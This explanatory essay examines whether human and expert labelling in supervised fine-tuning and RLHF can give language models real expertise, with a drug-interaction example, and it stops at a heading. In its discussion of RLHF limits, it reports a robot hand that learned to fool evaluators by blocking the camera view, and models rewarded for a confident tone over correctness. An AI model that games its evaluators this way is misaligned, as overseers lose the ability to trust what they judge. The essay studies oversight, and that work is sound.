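# Can human labelling supply the expertise that new AI systems need?

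## How do human labels train a model, and why might they fall short?

Human labelling means producing examples and judgements for a machine-learning model to learn from. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, a labeller may write a sample answer to a question, pick the better of two answers, or grade an answer against a list of criteria. Critics hold that this work cannot give a model deep knowledge of a field. They argue that ordinary labellers lack that knowledge, that experts are scarce and expensive, and that models, if they keep improving, will eventually do work that even experts cannot judge. How much of this is right depends on how labels change a model.

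Developers train these models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). This phase uses most of the computing. The resulting model predicts text well but doesn't necessarily answer questions well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, a model OpenAI had trained two years earlier. They asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, which is a reasonable guess about what might come next on a web page. Developers use human labels in the second phase, post-training, which covers all the training after pretraining.

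### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The right answer is cautious, because ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, and taking both can harm the kidneys in some patients.

A labeller first writes out an answer, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The loss, meaning the number that training pushes down, is

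loss = −Σ log p(next token of the answer | the prompt and the answer so far)

with the sum running over every token the labeller wrote. Where the model gives the labeller's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it adds 0.69. Pretraining uses the same loss, only on text that nobody wrote to order. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If the labeller wrote that the two drugs are fine together, the loss falls just as smoothly while the model learns to write that.

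Writing answers is slow, and people often find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one. So the model now generates two answers to the ibuprofen question, A and B, and a labeller chooses between them. A choice of this kind, a preference label, carries very little information, at most one bit. It also covers only the two answers in front of the labeller, while the developer wants a score for answers that nobody has read. A second network, the reward model, therefore learns from many thousands of such choices to give any answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

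P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The predicted probability that a labeller would pick A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, while a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and equal scores give 0.5. (Elo ratings in chess similarly turn a difference in points into a chance of winning.) Training then compares the prediction with the labeller's actual choice. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. In the second case, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

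People play no part in the last step. The model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole arrangement, from the comparisons onward, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form the algorithm raises this quantity:

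score − β · log( p_now(answer) / p_SFT(answer) )

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its SFT version. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was in that version, the penalty is 2.3 times β, a constant the developer sets. Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates the judge, and too much training against an approximation leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

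The scheme is attractive because it needs few human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted it to work with non-expert teachers who could recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. Their contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over each pair. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, without anyone having to work out how its joints should move. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless teachers by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the reward model from treating any single choice as certain.

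Anyone can recognise a backflip, but a reader who doesn't know the pharmacology may not be able to tell a careful right answer to the ibuprofen question from a confident wrong one.

### Who taught InstructGPT

InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard historical example of the pipeline, and Ouyang and colleagues describe its labellers in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers (with a soft cutoff at 75%), and how well they answered delicate prompts (with a soft cutoff at 6 out of 7). The researchers also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to spot offensive speech about. None of these criteria concerned knowledge of a subject. Nineteen labellers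 later answered a survey, which suggested that they were mostly under 35 and mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia.

| Stage | What a labeller supplied | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A written answer | 12,725 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 |

Labellers wrote both the prompts and the answers for 11,295 of the 12,725 SFT examples. The researchers built several examples from one instruction by swapping the sample questions inside it, so the table counts some instructions more than once. The answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens (perhaps a dozen words) on prompts the labellers had written and 39 tokens on customers' prompts. The 33,207 rankings contain more comparisons than the table suggests. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so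 the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor each judge most of these comparisons.

Two labellers agreed in 72.6% of cases, give or take 1.5 points, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random. Some of the disagreement may reflect ignorance, but much of the work was a matter of taste. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and two sensible people can disagree about which of two stories is better. Selecting labellers more carefully did not raise agreement. A second group of contractors, hired from the same vendors without any screening, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. An agreement rate measures how similar the labellers' judgements are, so even a high rate would not show that those judgements are right.

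The training worked very well, judged by the labellers' own preferences. They preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-3 with its 175 billion. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pretraining needed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports similar success with even less instruction. The researchers skipped the stage of written answers and mostly let their crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. When they hired professional writers to play the assistant, crowdworkers preferred the model to the writers about 57% of the time, though Bai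 and colleagues warn against reading much into that figure.

Preference labels from people with no special training can therefore turn a text predictor into an assistant that such people like, and perhaps prefer to a human writer. This is weak evidence about expertise, because the people who judged the result had the same kind of background as the people who supplied the labels. OpenAI also gave its labellers a general instruction to skip any evaluation for which they lacked the expertise, so a prompt like the ibuprofen one may well have produced no label.

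InstructGPT's habit of hedging shows how literally a model can pick up what labellers reward. Ouyang and colleagues asked it what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer began with a claim that the result couldn't be predicted accurately because many factors were involved. The researchers suspect that they at least partly caused this habit. They had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, which would have taught the reward model to score hedging highly. Someone who knew the subject would hedge on a question about ibuprofen but not on the one about the pumpkin. If the labels don't mark that difference, the reward model can't reliably learn it from them.

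### The critics' claim and its origin

An early version of the worry was that careful evaluation takes too long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes an office-cleaning robot whose owner wants a room that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can do well on those signals by hiding the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues called the problem scalable oversight, and one of the remedies they listed was to train a model on a limited number of full inspections to predict their results, which is what a reward model does. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the paper, helped build a reward model for human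 preferences a year later, so RLHF began in part as an answer to this problem.

The remedy assumes that expensive human judgements are correct. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) challenge this in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They divide the problems with RLHF into "tractable" ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and "fundamental" ones, which would take a different method to overcome. They class careless mistakes as tractable, but argue that people also judge difficult tasks poorly even with full information and plenty of time, which they class as fundamental. Their best evidence comes from a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. Summaries are also easier to evaluate than many other outputs,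 because the evaluator can check them against the source text.

Casper and colleagues also list models' ability to mislead people as a fundamental problem. The reward model learns from human approval, so it also rewards qualities that win approval without making an answer correct. A confident tone is a likely example. They describe a robot hand trained by RLHF to grasp an object, whose human judges saw only a flat picture of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping in the picture.

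More labels do not remove an error that most of the labellers share. In a numerical example from the same paper, evaluators always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 when they recognise its worth, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model scores it 0.41 higher than B. Another million labels would make that estimate more precise, but the model would still rank A above B, even though B is worth more. The same would happen if B were the ibuprofen answer that mentions the kidneys and only four labellers in ten knew enough to see why the warning matters. A large sample averages out random mistakes, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, but not shared ignorance. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards the answers that this ignorance favours.

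Two trade-offs limit what can be gained by hiring people who know the answer, and Casper and colleagues call both fundamental. The first is that any budget forces a choice between quantity and quality of feedback. The second is between quick feedback and detailed feedback. A comparison takes seconds but conveys little information, while a written correction conveys much more but takes effort, and its quality is limited by the skill of the person who writes it.

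In its strongest form, the claim is that a reward model can learn only the distinctions that appear in its labels, and that in an expert field, labels from non-experts don't separate correct answers from plausible ones. Experts can provide labels that do, slowly and at a price, as long as they can still tell which answer is better. Once they can't, nobody provides such labels, and training continues to reward answers that look right.

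Most steps in that argument are hard to dispute, but it relies on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the model could get the distinction only from the labels. The model has already been trained on a large share of the written record, and may need only a little help to use the distinction. The second is that labellers work unaided and pass on only a verdict. A labeller with a reference book, a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria) or a program that checks the answer is in a better position. Casper and colleagues also use "fundamental" in a narrower sense than the word suggests, to mean problems that RLHF cannot repair from within, which leaves open whether some other use of human knowledge could.

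### Three meanings of "scale"

Arguments over whether human labelling "scales" often go wrong because the word can mean three different things, and the answer may differ for each.

It can mean more labels of the kind that developers already collect. The questions then are how many more people a company can recruit and pay, and how much the model gains from the millionth comparison. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on keeping AI systems to human intentions, treats the cost of frequent human evaluation as a separate problem from the difficulty of the work. The office robot is an example, because its owner could judge the room but doesn't have the time.

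Human labelling can require more fields of expertise, each with its own competent judges, even in specialities with very few practitioners. A thousand extra labels from a cardiologist do little to help a model answer a question about leases. How serious this problem is depends on how far training in one field carries over to others. InstructGPT offers some encouragement. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet it could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code. Ouyang and colleagues consider this carry-over important because paying people to supervise every task would cost far too much. However, they showed it with a few examples and did not measure it. The examples show that the tendency to follow instructions carried over, but a model can follow instructions in an unfamiliar field without knowing the right answer.

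The 2016 term "scalable oversight" can also refer to supervising work that is too hard for the labeller to judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) uses it for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. A bigger budget buys more labels and, up to a point, labels in more fields, but it may not buy this kind of supervision, because there may be nobody with the missing skill. Researchers have proposed methods and tried them in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case yet of a leading AI laboratory using one in production.

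## Can fine-tuning teach a model expertise it does not already have?

If pretraining has already given a model the distinctions an expert draws, a few good labels may be enough to get the model to use them. If it hasn't, the labels have to supply the expertise, which could take far more text than experts can write.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call this an over-simplification at best. They defend a version of the opposing view, that fine-tuning can also add knowledge and skill if the examples are numerous and specific enough.

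Each account could be right about a different part of expertise. To answer the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist needs to know the fact that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, and to follow a procedure of checking the patient's other drugs, kidney function and intended dose. Deciding whether a patient with a bad back and slightly weak kidneys may take ibuprofen for two days also calls for judgement, because the pharmacist still has to weigh the facts after gathering them all and following every step.

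### The arithmetic of size

A developer who pays experts for 10,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens each gets 5 million tokens. That is one three-millionth the size of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus, or about one word in thirty full-length novels. Such a small addition may still teach a model something substantial.

The ratio shows that experts can't redo a model's general training. It is much weaker evidence about a single field, because almost none of the 15 trillion tokens concerns any particular drug. Suppose that 1 million of them discuss painkillers and blood-pressure medicine together (an invented figure). Five million more on the same subject would multiply the model's exposure by six. Developers also repeat fine-tuning examples. Zhou and colleagues went through theirs 15 times, whereas Google went through the corpus for its PaLM model only once. A token count also doesn't measure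 how useful the text is for training. A fact may take a dozen tokens to state, and once a model learns to ask about kidneys, that habit can affect every later answer about painkillers.

Post-training can also be large. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) puts the largest current efforts at hundreds of billions of tokens, about as much text as GPT-3's pretraining. Three hundred billion tokens would be 2% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Human experts do not write text on that scale, and developers often generate it with other models. Experiments are needed to show whether a few million tokens from experts can do anything useful.

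### A thousand examples, or forty

Zhou and colleagues tested their hypothesis by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of these from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used no preference labels or reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

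This was a striking result in 2023, but the judges, like InstructGPT's, had no special training, and many of the prompts asked for things like parenting advice, recipes and travel plans. We can't tell from this result whether a thousand examples would be enough to train an assistant that a pharmacist would trust.

Google's work on Med-PaLM comes closer to answering this, because clinicians wrote the examples and judged the results. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes adapting Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters that could already answer 67.6% of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Five clinicians wrote sample answers to questions from the public and discarded any question they felt they could not answer ideally, which left 40 examples. The researchers then froze the model's weights and trained only a "soft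 prompt", a short series of numerical vectors that the model processes before the question, as if they were extra words.

Other clinicians judged the answers to 140 new questions without knowing who or what had written them. They found that 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of both Med-PaLM's answers and those written by clinicians. The share showing correct recall of medical knowledge rose from 76.3% for Flan-PaLM to 95.4% for Med-PaLM, close to the clinicians' 97.8%. Only one clinician judged each answer, so these percentages are rough, but the gains are too large for that to explain them.

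Forty answers can't have contained the medical knowledge needed for 140 other questions, and the frozen weights couldn't store anything new. Flan-PaLM must therefore have had most of this knowledge already and often failed to use it. The superficial alignment hypothesis looks roughly right for medical facts that were in a large model's pretraining data, and a very small amount of expert work can improve the model's answers a lot.

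### Learning an expert's manner without the knowledge

Fine-tuning examples can also contain knowledge that the model lacks. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT, a much more capable model. Their largest runs used 150 million tokens, thirty times as many as the 10,000 demonstrations above contain. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the best of the fine-tuned models with ChatGPT, and rated around 70% of the fine-tuned model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

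On standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, however, the imitation models scored no higher than the same models before fine-tuning, and sometimes lower. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's answer to a prompt contained a list, the untuned LLaMA model also produced one 13% of the time, while the model fine-tuned on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When the researchers asked how one type of learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave a well-organised list of differences that was completely wrong.

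In this experiment, ChatGPT stood in for the expert, and most of its demonstrations reflected more knowledge than the model trained on them had. A weak base model trained on demonstrations by real pharmacists might similarly learn to sound like a pharmacist without gaining a pharmacist's knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues warn that crowdworkers without expertise can easily miss the difference, so the usual evaluation could wrongly count the training as a success.

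A narrower dataset in the same study gave better results. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, and tested the models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of similar facts. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before fine-tuning, 15 after training on ChatGPT's general conversations and 27 after training on the short questions. ChatGPT scored 31, so the short questions closed 7 of the 11 points between the original model and ChatGPT. But 6,000 questions about other people and places can hardly have contained most of the test answers. The model more likely learned to give short, direct answers using facts from its earlier training, which would make this another example of fine-tuning drawing out existing knowledge.

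### Facts

Researchers can tell whether fine-tuning added a fact only if they know the model lacked it beforehand. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question many times, varying the sample questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different proportions of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others. Once it had learned them, it began to hallucinate, giving wrong answers to questions about things it had known before.

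One explanation is that such examples teach the model to guess, because they reward it for giving answers it has no grounds for. Gudibande and colleagues had already endorsed this explanation, which they credit partly to the OpenAI researcher John Schulman. It would be a problem for expert demonstrations, because the more an expert knows, the more often their answers go beyond what the model knows.

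In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, that accuracy stayed at about 96%.

They then taught the model invented facts, some about subjects with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, and others about subjects named with random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random codes did almost no damage, even when the researchers taught the model a million of them. If the harm came from learning to guess, the codes should have been as harmful as the names. A million facts should also have caused trouble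 if the model were running out of room to store them. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly disturb old ones that the model represents in a similar way. A new drug whose name and use resemble those of existing drugs seems to be a typical case, although they didn't test medicine.

The damage is also largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues briefly trained the model on known facts, saved a copy, and then trained the model further with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. (The drift penalty in RLHF works in much the same way.) Accuracy on the separate set of old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. They tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. Still, the 2024 result no longer looks like a general reason to avoid teaching facts by fine-tuning.

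A model that can repeat a fact can't necessarily use it. Kaplan and colleagues measured learning by asking the training questions again. Raghavendra and colleagues set a harder test, using 100 news events from after March 2023. The pretraining data of Llama-3 8B, another Meta model, ends that month. For each event they wrote a direct question and a follow-up that took one more step. For example, Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question asked which artist had that song, and the follow-up asked who that artist's father was.

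They compared fine-tuning with two alternatives, continued pretraining and retrieval. Continued pretraining trains the model further to predict the next token in plain text, here the descriptions of the events. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and adds relevant text to its prompt when a question arrives. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a model that had already practised multi-step questions on unrelated subjects.

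| How the model received the events | Direct questions | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32 | 27 |
| Continued pretraining | 34 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on the direct questions | 81 | 55 |
| Retrieval | 86 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | 100 | 71 |

The second column is the better guide, because fine-tuning on the direct questions gave the model the answers tested in the first. In that column, retrieval beat fine-tuning by 16 points, and using both was no better than retrieval alone. Without the earlier practice on multi-step questions, the model answered only 34% of the follow-ups correctly, even with the event in its prompt. That practice contained no news about the events, so it had taught the model how to use a fact it was given.

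The comparison favours retrieval in one respect, because the researchers always supplied the right event, while a real search system sometimes finds the wrong document or nothing. Searching also takes time. The test put continued pretraining at a disadvantage too, because three passes over 100 short descriptions is very little text for that method. Developers of medical models use it on a larger scale. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes MedicalGPT, a project that adds a second round of pretraining before supervised fine-tuning.

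It's hard to tell how much such specialised training contributes. According to the survey, Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 85% on medical exam questions, about 18 points more than its predecessor, but Google had also switched to a newer base model. In the original Med-PaLM work, the general-purpose Flan-PaLM beat PubMedGPT, a model trained only on biomedical papers and abstracts, by 67.6% to 50.3%. Flan-PaLM was also 200 times larger, so the result suggests that specialised text can't make up for a very large difference in size, but it doesn't show that general text is better than medical text.

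Retrieval is the best-supported way to give a model facts that experts can write down, and it's also easier to keep current. When advice about lisinopril changes, an expert can edit one document instead of writing new demonstrations and waiting for the next training run.

### Procedures

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested procedures, where fine-tuning did much better. They trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the judging instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. Much of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis came from preferences of this kind, which in this case favoured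 the model that solved fewer problems.

The mistakes show what the mathematics examples taught. A hundred examples were enough to fix most errors of format, just as the hypothesis would predict. Errors of reasoning kept falling all the way to the full set of 7,500. Across several tasks and models, accuracy roughly followed a power law,

accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b depends on the task and the model. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. The growth has to level off eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Raghavendra and colleagues did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and has an obvious interest in finding that more of it helps, but anyone can check the right answer to a school mathematics problem.

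A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the model could already reason and only learned to do so more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues partly allow for this when they write that models may "learn to apply it effectively". A study of a different procedure shows how hard it is to distinguish gaining an ability from using an existing one more reliably. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) gave models two accounts of the same event and asked them to extract every point on which the accounts agreed or conflicted, and every point found in only one. Even small models were fairly good at telling whether two sentences agreed or conflicted when shown the pair. They did much worse when they had to find the pairs themselves.

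Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 pairs of accounts raised its scores by 15 to 28 points, and a fraction of that data was enough for much of the gain. The model became better at finding conflicts than a related model four times its size. Before training, it could recognise a conflict but could not search two documents for one. A reviewer comparing two reports of a drug trial also needs to be able to search for conflicts, so this ability seems to be more than a matter of style. Other models wrote the training answers, and people checked a sample. Even after training, the results on agreement and conflict were well short of satisfactory.

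Hassid and colleagues removed the ambiguity by including models that had no knowledge or skills to bring out. They took pretrained Qwen 2.5 models and made copies with random weights, then trained both kinds on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions in either mathematics or programming. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 14-billion-parameter models solved on a single attempt. The researchers relaxed the rules on answer format for the model with no fine-tuning.

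| Training | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining, no fine-tuning | 56.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| Brief pretraining, then fine-tuning | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Full pretraining, then fine-tuning | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

Fine-tuning alone took a randomly initialized network to 51% on competitive programming, 9 points behind the fully pretrained version. The makers of the training sets had filtered out questions that closely resembled the test problems, so copying is unlikely to explain the result. In mathematics, brief pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of the usual amount, closed most of the remaining gap. The strict form of the superficial alignment hypothesis is therefore false, since supervised examples can teach difficult procedures to a network that has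 learned nothing else.

But they did it with millions of questions and answers, about 3.2 million in the mathematics set alone. If an expert needed half an hour for each, writing them would take 1.6 million hours, or 800 years of full-time work. The skill was also narrow. Models trained on mathematics did poorly at programming and vice versa, even when they had been fully pretrained first. Contest problems suit this kind of training because they need little knowledge of the world. A randomly initialized network trained on pharmacists' answers would also have to learn all its pharmacology from those answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also teach procedures whose results a program can check, such as writing code, though Hassid and colleagues point out that the model must already get some answers right.

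### Judgement

None of these experiments cleanly separates judgement from knowledge, but some of the Med-PaLM results are relevant to the distinction. Part of a clinician's judgement is deciding what a patient needs to know. Before the model was tuned on the clinicians' 40 examples, 47.2% of its answers left out important information, and afterwards 15.1% did. The examples apparently changed the model's general standard for what a medical answer should include.

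Fine-tuning did not make the model more accurate. The share of answers containing something incorrect or inappropriate was 16.1% before and 18.7% after, compared with 1.4% for the clinicians. The increase amounts to three or four answers out of 140, which could easily be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Longer, fuller answers may have given the model more chances to make mistakes. For example, an answer on ibuprofen might mention the kidneys but get the safe dose wrong.

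LIMA is a smaller example. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples involved toxic or malicious requests, each with a carefully written refusal or partial refusal. The finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. It had learned the usual response to an obviously bad request, but the 13 examples helped less with hidden intentions, where judgement matters most.

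Demonstrations of expert judgement record a decision but may not show the reasons for it. Suppose a pharmacist advises a patient with weak kidneys not to take ibuprofen with lisinopril. The model could learn from this that nobody should combine the two drugs, or that only people with weak kidneys shouldn't. It needs a case where the two rules give different answers to tell which is right. If ten yes-or-no factors might matter, they have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have over a million. A pretrained model has already learned enough medicine to guess that kidney function is more relevant than the patient's surname. But where its background knowledge is poor, even thousands of demonstrations will leave most combinations uncovered.

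### What 10,000 demonstrations could teach

Suppose pharmacists write the 10,000 demonstrations, and the developer has a strong base model already trained on a great deal of medical text.

If the aim is to add facts, the model probably has enough room for them. At three new facts each, the demonstrations would contain 30,000 facts, and Kaplan and colleagues taught a very small model about 7,600. But the developer would need to keep the model from losing what it already knew, and the model might still struggle to reason with the new facts. The pharmacists' time would probably be better spent on a reliable reference text for the model to consult.

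Demonstrations are better used to teach procedures. About 100 should be enough to teach the format of an answer. Teaching the steps takes more, as Raghavendra and colleagues saw large gains from 1,000 examples of one kind of problem and further gains up to 7,500. At that rate, 10,000 demonstrations would cover about one to ten procedures, such as checking for drug interactions or adjusting a dose for kidney disease. This estimate assumes that the model already has the underlying skills. If it had to learn those too, the millions of worked solutions that Hassid and colleagues used would be a better guide to the number needed.

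For judgement, a few dozen good examples can change what a model normally includes, leaves out or refuses to do. We don't know how many it would take for the model to get the difficult cases right. That may depend less on the number of examples than on whether the pharmacists choose cases where a small change in the patient should change the advice.

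## What does an expert's feedback offer that a generic label does not?

Pharmacists can do more for a model than write demonstrations. Suppose a 72-year-old man with slightly weak kidneys takes lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water). He has hurt his back and asks a model whether he can take ibuprofen three times a day for a week. The model replies that he can, as long as he takes it with food. It adds that ibuprofen may raise his blood pressure a little, so he should check it every morning and can carry on if the readings stay normal.

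This advice is dangerous. Ibuprofen narrows the small arteries that bring blood to the kidney's filters, lisinopril widens the ones that take it away, and the diuretic leaves less fluid in the bloodstream. Together, the three drugs can lower the pressure in the filters so much that the kidneys begin to fail, and the patient's blood pressure readings might look normal throughout.

### Five things a pharmacist can supply

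The simplest thing an expert offers is a correct verdict. Suppose a labeller compares this answer with one that tells the man to avoid ibuprofen and speak to his doctor. A layperson might well prefer the answer that permits ibuprofen, because it deals with his question and gives practical tips. A pharmacist would prefer the warning. Both choices are ordinary preference labels carrying at most one bit, and the developer can use either without changing the pipeline, but they push the reward model in opposite directions.

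A verdict applies to the whole answer, though, so a low score counts against the reasonable advice to take ibuprofen with food as much as against the dangerous part. A pharmacist can also mark the sentence about normal readings as the mistake and explain that the model treated blood pressure as the only risk. Marking one sentence out of four adds at most two bits of information. The explanation is probably more useful, because it still holds if the painkiller is naproxen or the blood-pressure drug is losartan. To use the explanation, the developer needs a way to train on written comments as well as scores.

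The pharmacist can also write a rubric for all answers of this kind. A good answer should cover the man's drugs together, include a question about how well his kidneys work, suggest a safer painkiller and list the symptoms that need urgent attention. Leaving out the kidneys is a far worse fault than leaving out the food. Other people or a model can then use the rubric to grade answers that the pharmacist never sees.

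None of this helps much if the model never produces a good answer. When both candidate answers permit the ibuprofen, the pharmacist's choice rewards one dangerous answer over another. A demonstration solves that problem by supplying a good answer.

Finally, a pharmacist can write a problem hard enough to teach the model something. Suppose the model now gets the man's question right 99% of the time. If it generates two answers, the chance that exactly one is right is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, so only about 20 in a thousand comparisons could teach the reward model to tell right from wrong on this question. If the model were right half the time, 500 could. If it were right 1% of the time, the number would again be about 20, so a problem can also be too hard. The pharmacist might make the question harder by having the man mention only Zestoretic, a single tablet that contains both lisinopril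 and hydrochlorothiazide. A layperson could also invent a harder-looking question, but probably couldn't be sure of the right answer.

### What more votes can and can't fix

Suppose the developer can't afford pharmacists and instead asks five ordinary labellers about each comparison, taking the majority's choice. If each labeller is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the chances that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time, more often than a single labeller. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, less often than a single labeller. Adding more labellers would make the majority more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

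| Chance that each voter is right | 1 voter | 5 voters | 25 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

This result is Condorcet's jury theorem. Its upper row favours generic labelling, because a majority vote of about 40 people who are each right 60% of the time is as accurate as one expert who is right 90% of the time. If an expert's label costs more than 40 times as much as a layperson's, the developer should buy lay labels.

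The man's question probably belongs in the lower row. Shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription and millions of people take lisinopril, so someone who knows nothing about kidneys has some reason to think the combination is fine. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, as in Casper and colleagues' numerical example.

Labellers' average accuracy can hide a group of hard questions that most of them get wrong, and on those questions a majority vote makes the results worse. For example, labellers might be right 60% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on the easy three-fifths of questions and 15% of the time on the rest. A majority of five would then be right on 99% of the easy questions and 3% of the hard ones. That is 61% overall, barely better than asking one person, and with more voters the figure falls back towards 60%. The voters also need to be independent, because a developer gains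 nothing by paying five labellers who all look up the same mistaken web page.

### How often experts and crowds disagree

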